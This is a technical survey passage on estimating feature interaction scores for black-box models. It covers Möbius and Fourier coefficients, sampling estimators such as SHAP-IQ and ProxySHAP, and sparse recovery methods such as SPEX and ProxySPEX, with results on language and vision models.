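The Möbius coefficient of the full set, $m(N)$, is a sum of all $2^n$ values of $v$, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If even one coalition has not been queried, changing its output by any amount would change $m(N)$ by the same amount, up to sign, without affecting the outputs already collected. Those outputs are therefore compatible with every possible value of $m(N)$. This is true whichever coalition is missing, so no strategy for choosing queries can determine $m(N)$ with fewer than $2^n$ of them.

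Knowing the range of the outputs helps a little. If the outputs are probabilities, each missing coalition adds at most 1 to the width of the interval that must contain $m(N)$, so with 1,000 missing coalitions the interval can still be 1,000 wide.

If the model's maximum order is known to be $s$, computing the coefficient $m(S)$ of a set $S$ of $s$ features takes only $2^s$ queries. The discrete derivative for $S$ is the same in every context, so one context is enough. No method can guarantee finding $m(S)$ with fewer queries, because the model might ignore every feature outside $S$. Each query would then give the output for only one of the $2^s$ ways to keep or mask the features in $S$, and $m(S)$ depends on all $2^s$ outputs.

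Measuring every coefficient takes more queries. With 20 features and a maximum order of five, there are 21,700 coefficients, and querying every coalition of up to five features determines them all. With 100 features, the same approach takes about 79 million queries. Algorithms such as SPEX need far fewer when nearly all the coefficients are zero.

### How noise grows with the order

Model outputs can be noisy. A language model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same input, and a small background sample gives only a rough average. Suppose each output has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. The discrete derivative of $s$ features in one context adds and subtracts $2^s$ outputs, so its variance is $2^s\sigma^2$. Averaging the derivative over all $2^{n-s}$ contexts gives each of the $2^n$ outputs a weight of $\pm 1/2^{n-s}$, and the variance becomes

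$$2^n \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{4^{\,n-s}} = \frac{4^s\sigma^2}{2^n}.$$

For 20 features, the two estimates compare as follows.

| Order $s$ | Queries for one context | Variance, one context | Variance, average over all contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $4\sigma^2$ | $0.000015\sigma^2$ |
| 5 | 32 | $32\sigma^2$ | $0.001\sigma^2$ |
| 10 | 1,024 | $1{,}024\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | $1{,}048{,}576\sigma^2$ | $1{,}048{,}576\sigma^2$ |

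Averaging over all contexts is much more precise for small sets, but it uses all 1,048,576 queries. Repeating each of the 32 queries for a five-way term 32,768 times would use the same number of queries and give the same variance. In general, $M$ queries spread evenly over the contexts give a variance of $4^s\sigma^2/M$ for a set of $s$ features, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, so each extra feature quadruples the number of queries needed for a given precision. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, estimating a five-way term with a standard error of 0.1 takes 1,024 queries, and a ten-way term takes about a million.

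Repeating a query is useless if the model is deterministic, because it returns the same output each time. The errors may then come from many small higher-order terms, and using different contexts lets some of them cancel.

### Why the Möbius basis amplifies noise

An error in one coalition's output changes the Möbius coefficient of every set that contains that coalition. If someone measures $v(1)$ in the running example as 2.1 instead of 2, $m(1)$ and $m(123)$ rise by 0.1, while $m(12)$ and $m(13)$ fall by 0.1. An error in $v(\varnothing)$ would change all eight coefficients, while an error in $v(123)$ would change only $m(123)$. Errors on the most heavily masked inputs, where models often behave least normally, therefore affect the most coefficients.

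A Fourier coefficient also adds and subtracts outputs, but it divides the result by $2^n$, so the error of 0.1 in $v(1)$ changes each of the eight Fourier coefficients by only 0.0125. With independent noise, every Fourier coefficient has variance $\sigma^2/2^n$, whatever its order, and these variances add up to $\sigma^2$. The variances of the Möbius coefficients add up to $3^n\sigma^2$, which for 20 features averages about $3{,}300\sigma^2$ per coefficient.

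A high-order AND is no easier to detect in the Fourier basis. The Fourier coefficient of a highest-order term is smaller than its Möbius coefficient by a factor of $2^s$, and converting it back to a Möbius coefficient multiplies the noise by the same factor. The resulting estimate has variance $4^s\sigma^2/2^n$, the same as the average over all contexts.

The Fourier basis has an advantage when the investigator knows that the high-order coefficients are zero. The Möbius coefficient of a pair is four times the sum of the Fourier coefficients of the pair and all its supersets. With 20 features, including every superset gives a variance of $4\sigma^2$, the same as measuring the pair directly. If the maximum order is five, only 988 of the 262,144 terms can be non-zero, and dropping the rest reduces the variance to about $0.015\sigma^2$.

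### Sharing queries among many interactions

Researchers often want scores for all pairs or triples, so it matters how many scores each query helps to estimate. Permutation sampling, the oldest of the methods below, uses each query for only a few scores. To estimate SII, it puts the features in random order and takes every run of $s$ neighbouring features as a set $S$. It then computes the discrete derivative of each $S$, with the features before the run as the context, which takes $2^s$ queries.

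For triples in a 14-word review, one random order takes 96 queries and updates 12 of the 364 scores. A budget of 16,384 queries therefore updates each score between five and six times on average. For STII, the context is the set of features that come before the first member of $S$ in the order. Each order then updates all 364 scores but takes 2,912 queries, so the same budget is enough for only five orders.

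#### SHAP-IQ

Fumagalli and colleagues designed SHAP-IQ so that every query updates every score. They rewrite the index as a sum over coalitions instead of contexts:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S|-|S \cap T|} \, w\big(|S|, |T \setminus S|\big) \, v(T),$$

where $w$ contains the index's usual weights. The outputs $v(T)$ in this sum do not depend on $S$; only their weights do. For the pair scores under SII in the running example, the terms are as follows.

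| Coalition | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output $v$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 9 | |
| Term for pair 12 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | −1 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Term for pair 13 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Term for pair 23 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −1 | 0 | 4.5 | 2 |

When there are too many coalitions to query, SHAP-IQ draws some at random, divides each term by the probability of drawing its coalition, and averages the results. This estimate is unbiased. With $M$ draws, the probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most the variance of a single reweighted term divided by $M\varepsilon^2$.

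That variance can be large. If all eight coalitions in the table are equally likely, a single draw estimates the score of pair 12 as 0, −8, 20 or 36. The true score is 5, and the standard deviation of a single estimate is 14.2. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take about 800 draws, although querying each of the eight coalitions once gives the exact score. SHAP-IQ therefore queries all the very small and very large coalitions when the budget allows, and samples only the sizes in between.

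The variance depends on the size of the outputs, not just the size of the interactions. Adding 100 to every output would leave the interactions unchanged but make the individual draws vary far more. SHAP-IQ subtracts $v(\varnothing)$ from every output, which removes this constant but not other large effects.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on 50 film reviews and 50 images with 14 features each, and on 50 synthetic games with 30 features each. SHAP-IQ was more accurate than permutation sampling for both SII and STII. For Faith-Shap, a regression method did better on the reviews, but SHAP-IQ did better on the synthetic games. The largest budget was 16,384 queries, enough to query every coalition of 14 features, so the results for reviews and images matter mainly at smaller budgets.

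Random sampling does not avoid the lower bound on queries for $m(N)$. With 20 features and outputs of magnitude about 1, 100,000 uniform draws estimate $F(N)$ with a standard error of about 0.003. But $m(N)$ is $2^{20}$ times as large, so the standard error of its estimate is about 3,300.

#### SVARM-IQ

SVARM-IQ also uses each query for every score, but reduces the variance by stratified sampling, as Thies and colleagues explain. For each set $S$, it groups the coalitions by which members of $S$ and how many other features they contain. It estimates the average output in each group, then combines these averages using the exact weights of the index. For a pair among 14 features, there are four ways to keep or mask the two features and 13 possible numbers of other features, from 0 to 12, which makes 52 groups.

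Chance differences in how often the groups appear in the sample no longer affect the result. For example, if $v$ is constant, every interaction estimate is exactly zero once each group has at least one query. Differences between outputs within a group still cause errors, so the method helps most when the outputs depend mainly on the number of features kept.

#### KernelSHAP-IQ

Regression methods apply the same kind of weighted fit that defines Faith-Shap, but only to the sampled outputs. The fit has one coefficient for each set of up to $k$ features. KernelSHAP-IQ changes the weights to estimate Shapley and Banzhaf interactions.

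These methods are accurate when queries are plentiful, but they need at least as many queries as coefficients. For 100 features, there are 5,050 coefficients up to order 2 and 166,750 up to order 3. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses the same kind of regression to estimate Shapley values, with a guarantee that the number of queries needed for a nearly optimal fit grows only slightly faster than the number of coefficients. The guarantee covers the fit as a whole, so an individual high-order coefficient can still be wrong. The number of arithmetic steps also grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of coefficients, and exceeds $10^{15}$ for all triples among 100 features.

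It also helps to query each coalition together with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the coalition masks. For single-feature scores, a linear regression on such pairs gives the same Shapley estimates as a regression that includes every pairwise term. The parity function of an even-sized set takes the same value on a coalition and its complement, so the difference between the two outputs contains no second-order Fourier terms. Pairing therefore removes pairwise interactions from the single-feature estimates but doesn't measure them.

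### Fitting trees to the model's outputs

ProxySHAP, developed by Thies and colleagues, fits a surrogate that can contain interactions without needing a separate coefficient for every possible set. It works as follows:

1. Draw coalitions so that every size is equally likely, and query the model on each.
2. Train boosted decision trees to predict the output from which features the coalition keeps.
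3. Calculate the trees' interactions exactly.
4. If the correction is likely to help, estimate the interactions in the residual, the difference between the model and the trees, using SHAP-IQ's formula. Add them to the trees' interactions.

The calculation in step 3 is simple because each split in these trees tests whether a feature is kept. A coalition reaches a particular leaf if it keeps every feature in some set $R$ and masks every feature in another set $L$. Suppose the leaf has value $c$. If $S$ contains a feature in neither $R$ nor $L$, the leaf contributes nothing to the interaction of $S$. Otherwise, the leaf's discrete derivative is nonzero only in contexts that keep the rest of $R$ and mask the rest of $L$. In those contexts, it is $-c$ if $S$ contains an odd number of features from $L$, and $c$ otherwise.

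If $a$ features of $R$ and $b$ features of $L$ lie outside $S$, the leaf's contribution to SII is

$$(-1)^{|S \cap L|} \, c \int_0^1 p^a (1-p)^b \, dp = (-1)^{|S \cap L|} \, c \, \frac{a! \, b!}{(a+b+1)!}.$$

For BII, the integral becomes $1/2^{a+b}$. To illustrate SII, a leaf with value 6 that requires features 1 and 2 to be kept and feature 3 to be masked contributes 3 to the SII of pair 12, −3 to that of pair 13 and −6 to that of the triple. The same values follow from the Möbius coefficients of the leaf's polynomial, $6x_1x_2(1-x_3)$.

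Adding up the leaves takes time proportional to the size of the trees. In tests on nine data sets, this was between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast as ProxySPEX's method, which first extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients. However, ProxySPEX's method was sometimes slightly faster for third-order interactions in trees of depth three.

Tree depth also limits the size of the interactions the trees can represent. The default depth is six, so the trees alone give a score of zero to any set of more than six features. For games with more than 1,000 features, Thies and colleagues got better pair scores with 2,000 trees of depth three, which cannot represent a four-way interaction. A setting that works well for pairs can therefore rule out higher-order interactions.

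#### When the correction helps

With all $2^n$ coalitions, the correction in step 4 gives the exact index. With fewer, it may add more noise than it removes bias. Thies and colleagues prove that for SII and a set $S$ of two or more features, SHAP-IQ's formula has a variance of at most

$$C \, \frac{n^{|S|-1}}{M} \, \max_T v(T)^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of sampled coalitions and $C$ depends only on the size of $S$. For a single feature, $\log n$ replaces the power of $n$. When the formula is applied to the residual, the largest residual replaces the largest output. If the trees reduce that maximum tenfold, the bound falls a hundredfold.

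The growth with $n$ comes from coalitions that have large weights but rarely appear in the sample. For a triple among 100 features, the coalition that keeps only those three has a weight of 1/98 in SII. Sampling evenly over coalition sizes draws it about once in 16 million queries. If it appears among 10,000 queries, it alone shifts the estimate by about 17 times the model's output for that coalition.

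Sampling for one chosen set $S$ avoids this problem. Drawing each coalition with probability proportional to its weight for $S$ limits the variance to at most $4^{|S|}/M$ times the largest squared output, regardless of the number of features. Testing one candidate triple can therefore take far fewer queries than estimating every triple at once.

Thies and colleagues recommend using the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. For 100 features, $n^{k-1}$ is 100 for pairs, 10,000 for triples and a million for four-way terms.

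Their experiments suggest that the second condition is too weak for triples. The correction improved pair scores in games with up to 90 features when the budget was large enough, but it made triple scores worse in games with more than 30 features, even at large budgets. For 40 features, $n^2$ is only 1,600. The condition does not account for the size of the interactions, and a small variance can still be large relative to a small three-way term. For Banzhaf pairs, the correction stopped helping at about 35 features with 35,000 queries, even though the bound for BII grows only with $\sqrt{n}$.

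The bound also assumes that the function does not depend on the sample. ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions to train the trees and to estimate the residual, so the bound does not strictly apply. Using separate coalitions would fix this, but it gave less accurate results in the tests.

#### Results on 54 data sets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with the other estimators on 54 data sets with 12 to 1,776 features, explaining 30 inputs from each. They took the competing methods from shapiq, an open-source Python library. They measured the squared error of the scores divided by the sum of the squared true scores. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better on pairs when the budget was large, as on three data sets with 33 to 36 features.

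In 24 of the 54 data sets, including every tabular one with more than 25 features, the explained model was an ensemble of boosted trees. This may favour ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees. ProxySHAP also did well on neural networks and on synthetic sums of ANDs, so its advantage does not come only from this resemblance. But the accuracy comparisons covered interactions of at most three features, so they give little evidence about larger ones.

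Another test used CLIP on 200 image–text pairs with about 60 to 72 features each. It added or removed features in order of importance and measured how quickly the output changed. With budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 model calls, ProxySHAP's pair scores ranked the features better than those from the original regression method or ProxySPEX. Here the residual correction made the calculation take about ten times as long without improving the result.

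### Exact computation from the model's structure

The leaf formula also gives exact interactions when the explained model is a tree ensemble. With a fixed baseline, a split has no effect if it sends the input and the baseline the same way. Every other split depends only on whether its feature is kept or masked, so the model's trees take the same form as ProxySHAP's. Thies and colleagues used this to calculate the true scores for their larger tabular data sets, averaging over 50 background samples. The method needs no queries, but it requires access to the splits and leaf values, so it can't be used on a black-box model.

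For graph neural networks, Muschalik and colleagues' exact method, described earlier, similarly saves model calls when interactions cannot extend beyond small neighbourhoods. The saving disappears if a neighbourhood contains most of the molecule.

A third kind of structure is the tensor network, which stores a large table of coefficients as a chain or tree of smaller tables. It can represent a polynomial in the $x_i$ without listing all $2^n$ coefficients. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* fits such a polynomial to the model and computes that polynomial's interactions exactly. To do this, it uses the polynomial in $t$ introduced earlier, which gives the derivative of $S$ when every other feature is present to the same degree $t$. This second polynomial has degree at most $n-k$, where $k$ is the size of $S$, so its values at $n-k+1$ points determine it.

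For pair 12 in the running example, two values are enough to recover $3 + 4t$, and averaging this over $t$ gives the pair's SII of 5. Each value takes $2^k$ evaluations of the tensor network. A pair among 20 features needs 19 values, so it takes 76 evaluations instead of 1,048,576. In tests on standard tabular data, the method ran 25 to 1,000 times as fast as KernelSHAP-IQ at similar accuracy.

These evaluations use the surrogate, but fitting it takes queries to the original model. If the surrogate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on every coalition, its $k$-way interactions can be off by as much as $2^k\varepsilon$. An output error of 0.01 can therefore become an error of 0.08 in a three-way interaction and 10.24 in a ten-way interaction. This bound applies to any surrogate, including ProxySHAP's trees, so a good fit to the outputs does not guarantee accurate high-order interactions.

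### Which models make exact computation hard?

Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, show that, for a given class of models, one can compute interaction indices in polynomial time if and only if one can compute the models' expected outputs in polynomial time. They assume that features are independent and that the indices' weights depend only on set sizes, as in SII and BII. Computing expected outputs from the indices also requires nonzero weight on the empty context, at least for single-feature scores.

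Linear regression and decision trees pass this test. Logistic regression does not, even though its logit is a sum of separate effects, because calculating its average probability exactly is intractable in general. The output scale can therefore determine whether an exact calculation is feasible. BII is easier to compute than most indices in one respect, because it requires only a fixed number of expected outputs for sets of a fixed size.

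The link between interactions and expected outputs comes from keeping each feature independently with probability $p$. The expected output is then

$$E(p) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} m(T) \, p^{|T|},$$

which is $2p + 3p^2 + 4p^3$ in the running example. The coefficient of $p^n$ is $m(N)$, so $n+1$ exact values of $E(p)$ are enough to determine it. For 20 features, that means 21 expected outputs instead of 1,048,576 model outputs.

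This does not contradict the lower bound, because each expected output is an average over all the coalitions. For a decision tree, this average can be calculated exactly and quickly from the leaves. For a black box, it must be computed by querying every coalition or estimated from a sample, and the sample estimate is far too imprecise. Even with the best choice of values for $p$, errors of size $\varepsilon$ in the expected outputs can change $m(N)$ by $2^{2n-1}\varepsilon$. For 20 features, keeping the error in $m(N)$ below 1 would require expected outputs accurate to within about two trillionths.

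## How can the large interactions be found among hundreds of features?

A model with 1,000 features has about 8 trillion sets of five features. Storing an eight-byte score for each would take 66 terabytes, so no method can check them all. The methods in this section assume that only a few coefficients are large and search for those.

If the assumption holds, the problem is much smaller. Identifying one set among 8 trillion takes about 43 yes-or-no answers, because $2^{43}$ is about 8.8 trillion. Identifying 100 sets would ideally take about 4,300. But a query never isolates the effect of one set, because each output combines the effects of a huge number of sets.

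### The sparse Möbius transform

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues add many Möbius coefficients together and then look for sums that contain only one large coefficient. They choose $b$ features and query the $2^b$ coalitions formed by keeping or masking each of them, while keeping all the other features. The Möbius transform of the results has $2^b$ entries, each the sum of $m(S)$ over all sets $S$ that contain the same chosen features. Engineers call this summing "aliasing".

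For example, if we choose only feature 1 in the running example, the two outputs are $v(23) = 0$ and $v(123) = 9$. So the sets without feature 1 total 0, and the sets with it total 2 + 3 + 4 = 9.

To find out which coefficients a total contains, we repeat the queries with one more feature masked throughout, which removes every set that includes this feature. A total with a single non-zero coefficient either stays the same or drops to zero, and the features that make it drop to zero are the members of that coefficient's set. Masking feature 3 lowers the 9 to 5, so that total must contain more than one coefficient. A fold with a different choice of features may isolate some of them. Once we know a coefficient, we can subtract it from the totals of the other folds, which may isolate more.

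Masking one feature at a time takes about 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 features. Masking features in groups takes fewer if the set is small. Robert Dorfman published the idea in 1943 as a way to find soldiers with syphilis. A laboratory can pool many blood samples and clear the whole group if the pool tests negative. Similarly, if masking a group of features leaves an isolated coefficient unchanged, none of those features belongs to the coefficient's set. Masking about $t \log n$ groups is enough to identify a set of at most $t$ features out of $n$.

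#### The guarantees and their assumptions

Kang and colleagues prove two results for a function with $K$ non-zero coefficients, each belonging to a set of features. The first assumes that the $K$ sets are chosen uniformly at random from all $2^n$ sets. In that case, the algorithm recovers every coefficient exactly with a number of queries proportional to $Kn$, and its chance of failure shrinks as $K$ grows. But a set chosen this way contains half the features on average, or 500 out of 1,000, which is far more than people expect an interaction in a trained model to involve.

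The second result covers sets chosen at random from those with at most $t$ features, where $t$ may grow with $n$ but no faster than about $n^{0.4}$. The number of queries is proportional to $K t \log n$. This result also allows noise, provided all the non-zero coefficients have the same magnitude. Real interactions, however, are unlikely to be scattered at random. Kang and colleagues note that words that form a strong pair probably also appear together in important triples.

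In a simulation with 1,000 features and 100 random coefficients, the algorithm recovered the function exactly from roughly 100,000 queries. The version for small sets did not consistently reach zero error with up to 1,000 features, possibly because the theory applies only in the limit of very large $n$. The noise-tolerant version used 1,000 groups in a test with 500 features, so at that size it was no more efficient than masking features one at a time.

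The tests on trained models were much smaller, with 30 medical measurements, film reviews of 17 to 38 words, and passages of 15 sentences. On the medical data and the reviews, the recovered terms predicted the outputs better than the same number of Shapley or Banzhaf values. On the passages, the difference was small, probably because a single sentence usually contained the whole answer.

Noise is the main obstacle to using the algorithm on large models. The second theorem assumes noise of the same size in every folded total, but the Möbius transform amplifies noise in the model's outputs, as the previous section showed. The SPEX paper (Kang et al.) says that the algorithm fails in practice because of this amplification. The many small coefficients that the theory treats as zero add to the problem.

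The first version could find an AND of any order if there were no noise, even one of 500 features, because an AND has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient. Noise can make it miss any term that is small compared with the amplified errors. The version for small sets can also miss terms with more than $t$ features.

### SPEX

To avoid amplifying noise, SPEX folds Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients.

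#### A folding example

Suppose a model has six features and only three non-zero Fourier coefficients, $F(2) = -3$, $F(34) = 2$ and $F(156) = 1$. We do not know these in advance. We choose two groups at random, $A = \{1,2,3\}$ and $B = \{3,5,6\}$, and query four coalitions: the empty one, $A$, $B$, and the features in exactly one group, $\{1,2,5,6\}$. The model outputs 0, 0, −4 and 4.

On these four coalitions, the parity function of a set $S$ depends only on whether $S$ has an odd or even number of members in $A$ and in $B$. Sets with the same pattern have equal parity functions on these coalitions, so their coefficients add up. The Fourier transform of the four outputs gives the total for each of the four patterns.

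| Members in $A$ | Members in $B$ | Total | Coefficients behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | none |
| odd | even | −2 | $F(2) + F(156) = -3 + 1$ |
| even | odd | 0 | none |
| odd | odd | 2 | $F(34) = 2$ |

To identify the sets, we flip one feature in all four coalitions, masking it where it was kept and keeping it where it was masked. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set includes that feature. The next table shows the effect on the two non-zero totals.

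| Feature flipped | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for odd, odd | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total for odd, even | −2 | −4 | 4 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| The same after removing $F(2)$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The odd–odd total changes sign for features 3 and 4 and always has magnitude 2, so it comes from the set 34 alone. The odd–even total changes magnitude, so it contains more than one coefficient.

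A second fold can separate them. With the groups $\{2,3,4\}$ and $\{3,5\}$, the set 2 is alone in its total, which gives $F(2) = -3$. Subtracting this coefficient from the first fold, with the sign reversed where feature 2 was flipped, leaves the last row of the table, whose signs identify the set 156. SPEX repeats such subtractions, known as message passing, until it can't isolate any more coefficients.

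#### Naming a set with fewer flips

The example takes up to 56 queries, only slightly fewer than the 64 needed to test all coalitions. With more features, SPEX saves queries by flipping groups of features instead of one at a time.

For single features, ten groups are enough to tell 1,000 apart. The features are numbered in binary, and each group contains those with a 1 in a particular digit. The ten signs then give the digits of the feature's number. This fails for larger sets, because flipping a group changes the sign only if the group contains an odd number of the set's members. Features 1 and 2, which are 01 and 10 in binary, together produce the same signs as feature 3, which is 11.

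A BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, solves this problem. It specifies about $t \log_2 n$ groups for which every set of at most $t$ features has its own pattern of signs. The Berlekamp–Massey decoding algorithm then calculates the set from its pattern without searching through candidates.

Some signs will be wrong because small coefficients share the same total. Kang and colleagues prove that the decoder still recovers the set if its size plus the number of wrong signs is at most $t$. They use $t = 5$, so the decoder tolerates three wrong signs for a pair and none for a set of five. SPEX reduces the problem by also trying to decode the pattern with some of the least certain signs reversed.

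#### The number of queries

SPEX uses three folds of $2^8$ coalitions each. For 1,000 features, this gives a budget of about

$$3 \cdot 2^8 \cdot 5 \cdot \log_2 1000 \approx 38{,}000.$$

The exact number of queries depends on the available code lengths. A code of length 1,023 has room for 973 features and 50 groups. With one unflipped round, the total is 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 queries. For 1,000 features, SPEX needs the next code length, which raises the total to 43,008. SPEX chooses all the queries in advance, so they can run in parallel.

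The budget grows slowly with the number of features, but it is only enough if there are few large coefficients. With 100 large coefficients at random positions, each has about a 68% chance of being alone in its total in any one fold, and a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of the three folds. With 1,000, the chance of being alone in at least one fold is only about 6%, so the subtractions have few isolated coefficients to start from.

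With a few dozen features, the search may be unnecessary. Thirty features have only 4,526 parity functions up to order three, so ordinary sparse regression can include them all. Kang and colleagues found that regression on parity functions usually predicts the outputs better than regression on ANDs.

#### Results on language models

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. The first used DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, on 160 film reviews, with words as features. The other two used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 examples from each of two question-answering data sets, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and each sentence was a feature. DROP questions require operations such as counting and adding facts from a paragraph, and each word was a feature.

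The table gives the average $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks per input. The single-feature column shows the best linear fit, and the pairs column shows Faith-Banzhaf at order 2, which must include every pair.

| Task | Number of features | SPEX | Single features | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
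| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

SPEX consistently beats the single-feature fit, and for the longest reviews it needs only 82 coefficients on average, far fewer than the number of words. But a fit with all pairs, where feasible, comes close to SPEX and does slightly better on HotpotQA. Most of the improvement in $R^2$ may therefore come from pairs, so these results are weak evidence that SPEX finds interactions among three or more features.

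HotpotQA allows a more direct check because people have marked the sentences needed for each answer. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions for each question and measured what share of their members were marked sentences. SPEX scored higher than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at order 3 for every number of queries tested. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences, out of 341,376 possible triples. The score does not test whether the order is right, because an interaction containing only one marked sentence counts as fully correct even if the model combines that sentence with two others.

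Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the altered trolley problem correctly only 11.8% of the time, about as rarely as GPT-4o mini, but SPEX found different interactions in the two models. One of the strongest in Llama was among the words "you haven't yet" in the final sentence, which is about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%. This supports the finding that the sentence misleads the model, but it doesn't show that the three words act together, because the deletion also removed many other words.

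SPEX also works on images. Kang and colleagues divided a picture of a dog with a basketball into 48 cells, blurred different combinations of them, and measured how likely a vision-language model was to repeat its original description. Interactions between dog cells and ball cells were positive, while those between different parts of the dog were negative.

#### Interactions above order five

The decoder's limit is $t = 5$, so it cannot return a set of more than five features. Suppose the model contains an AND of six features with a Möbius coefficient of 1. In the Fourier basis, this becomes 64 coefficients of magnitude 1/64. Even if SPEX finds all of them except the one for the full set, converting the result to Möbius coefficients gives six five-way terms of 1/2 each and no six-way term. This surrogate would have an $R^2$ of 62/63, or 98%, even though its highest order is five instead of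 six.

SPEX can also miss smaller sets. When a five-way AND has a coefficient of 1, the Fourier coefficient for all five features together is only 1/32, which larger coefficients in the same total can easily hide.

### ProxySPEX

Running a large model 40,000 times to explain one answer is often too expensive. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries by assuming that the large Fourier coefficients form a hierarchy, meaning that a set with a large coefficient usually has subsets with large coefficients too. Boosted decision trees are good at finding such sets because they can start with one feature and add others one split at a time.

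Like the later ProxySHAP, ProxySPEX trains the trees to predict the model's outputs, but it uses uniformly random masks. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest ones, usually about 200 being enough. An optional last step refits these coefficients to the model's outputs.

#### Reading the coefficients from a tree

As before, let $\chi_i$ be +1 if feature $i$ is masked and −1 if it is kept. If a tree splits on feature $i$, with $L$ as the function on the masked side and $R$ as the function on the kept side, the whole tree computes

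$$\frac{L + R}{2} + \chi_i \, \frac{L - R}{2}.$$

Applying this formula from the leaves up to the root gives all the Fourier coefficients. Take a tree that outputs 0 if feature 1 is masked, 2 if feature 1 is kept without feature 2, and 5 if both are kept. These are the values of the running example with feature 3 masked. The split on feature 2 gives $3.5 - 1.5\chi_2$. Combining this with the 0 on the other side of the root gives

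$$1.75 - 1.75\chi_1 - 0.75\chi_2 + 0.75\chi_1\chi_2.$$

As with ProxySHAP, tree depth limits the order of the interactions that ProxySPEX can find. ProxySPEX chooses a depth of three, five or unlimited by cross-validation, which tests each setting on masks left out of training. A depth of three may give the best $R^2$ even when the black-box model has interactions among more than three features, because those interactions account for so little of the variance.

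#### How strong is the evidence for a hierarchy?

Butler and colleagues measure hierarchy with the direct subset rate. They take the feature sets with the $k$ largest Fourier coefficients and remove one feature at a time from each set. The rate is the share of the resulting subsets that are also among the top $k$, averaged over the sets. For the list $\emptyset$, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8, because $\{1,3\}$ has the subset $\{1\}$ on the list but not the subset $\{3\}$.

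They ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until its $R^2$ exceeded 0.9, then calculated the rate for several values of $k$. It was always above 80%. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because single features can inflate the figure, since their only subset of this kind is the empty set. A list with the empty set, 80 single features and 19 triples would score 81% even if it contained none of the pairs inside the triples.

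The staircase rate is stricter. It counts a set only if the set can be built up one feature at a time with every intermediate set on the list. This rate was close to 100%, which makes the evidence more convincing. The strictest rate, which requires every subset to be on the list, fell somewhat as $k$ grew. All three rates depend on the coefficients that SPEX found, so they provide little evidence about sets above its size limit.

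A hierarchy of Fourier coefficients also doesn't require a hierarchy of Möbius coefficients. The AND of three features has only one non-zero Möbius coefficient, but its eight Fourier coefficients all have the same magnitude, so it satisfies every version of the hierarchy assumption. Each single feature has a non-zero Fourier coefficient because keeping that feature raises the average output. ProxySPEX can therefore find a triple that has no effect unless all three features are present.

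#### Fewer queries for the same accuracy

Butler and colleagues compared methods on film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned images, with between 60 and 512 features per input. They used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ queries, which is about 6,900 to 27,700 for a 400-word review. Over this range, the $R^2$ of ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% higher than that of a sparse linear fit. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same $R^2$.

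The time saved was smaller because training the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP, a larger model. The advantage should grow when each query takes longer to run.

Another test used each surrogate to choose the features whose removal should change the output most. Removing the features chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by the linear fit. With the same number of queries, SPEX beat the linear fit only on the reviews.

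#### Training images and attention heads

Butler and colleagues treated the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 as the players in the game. The output was a trained classifier's margin on a test image, which is its logit for the correct class minus its highest logit for any other class. Each query requires training a new classifier on a subset of the images. They used the results of 300,000 such training runs from earlier research, each with half the images.

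In an analysis of 60 test images, pairs of near-duplicate training images often overlapped in their effect. Other pairs, often from different classes, had more effect together than separately. The rule used to choose these pairs is a heuristic, and in one case it selected similar bird images as an example of complementary ones. Some interactions that look strong could also be due to chance, because there are 1.25 billion possible pairs. Retraining the classifier without a particular pair, and again without each member alone, would test their interaction directly.

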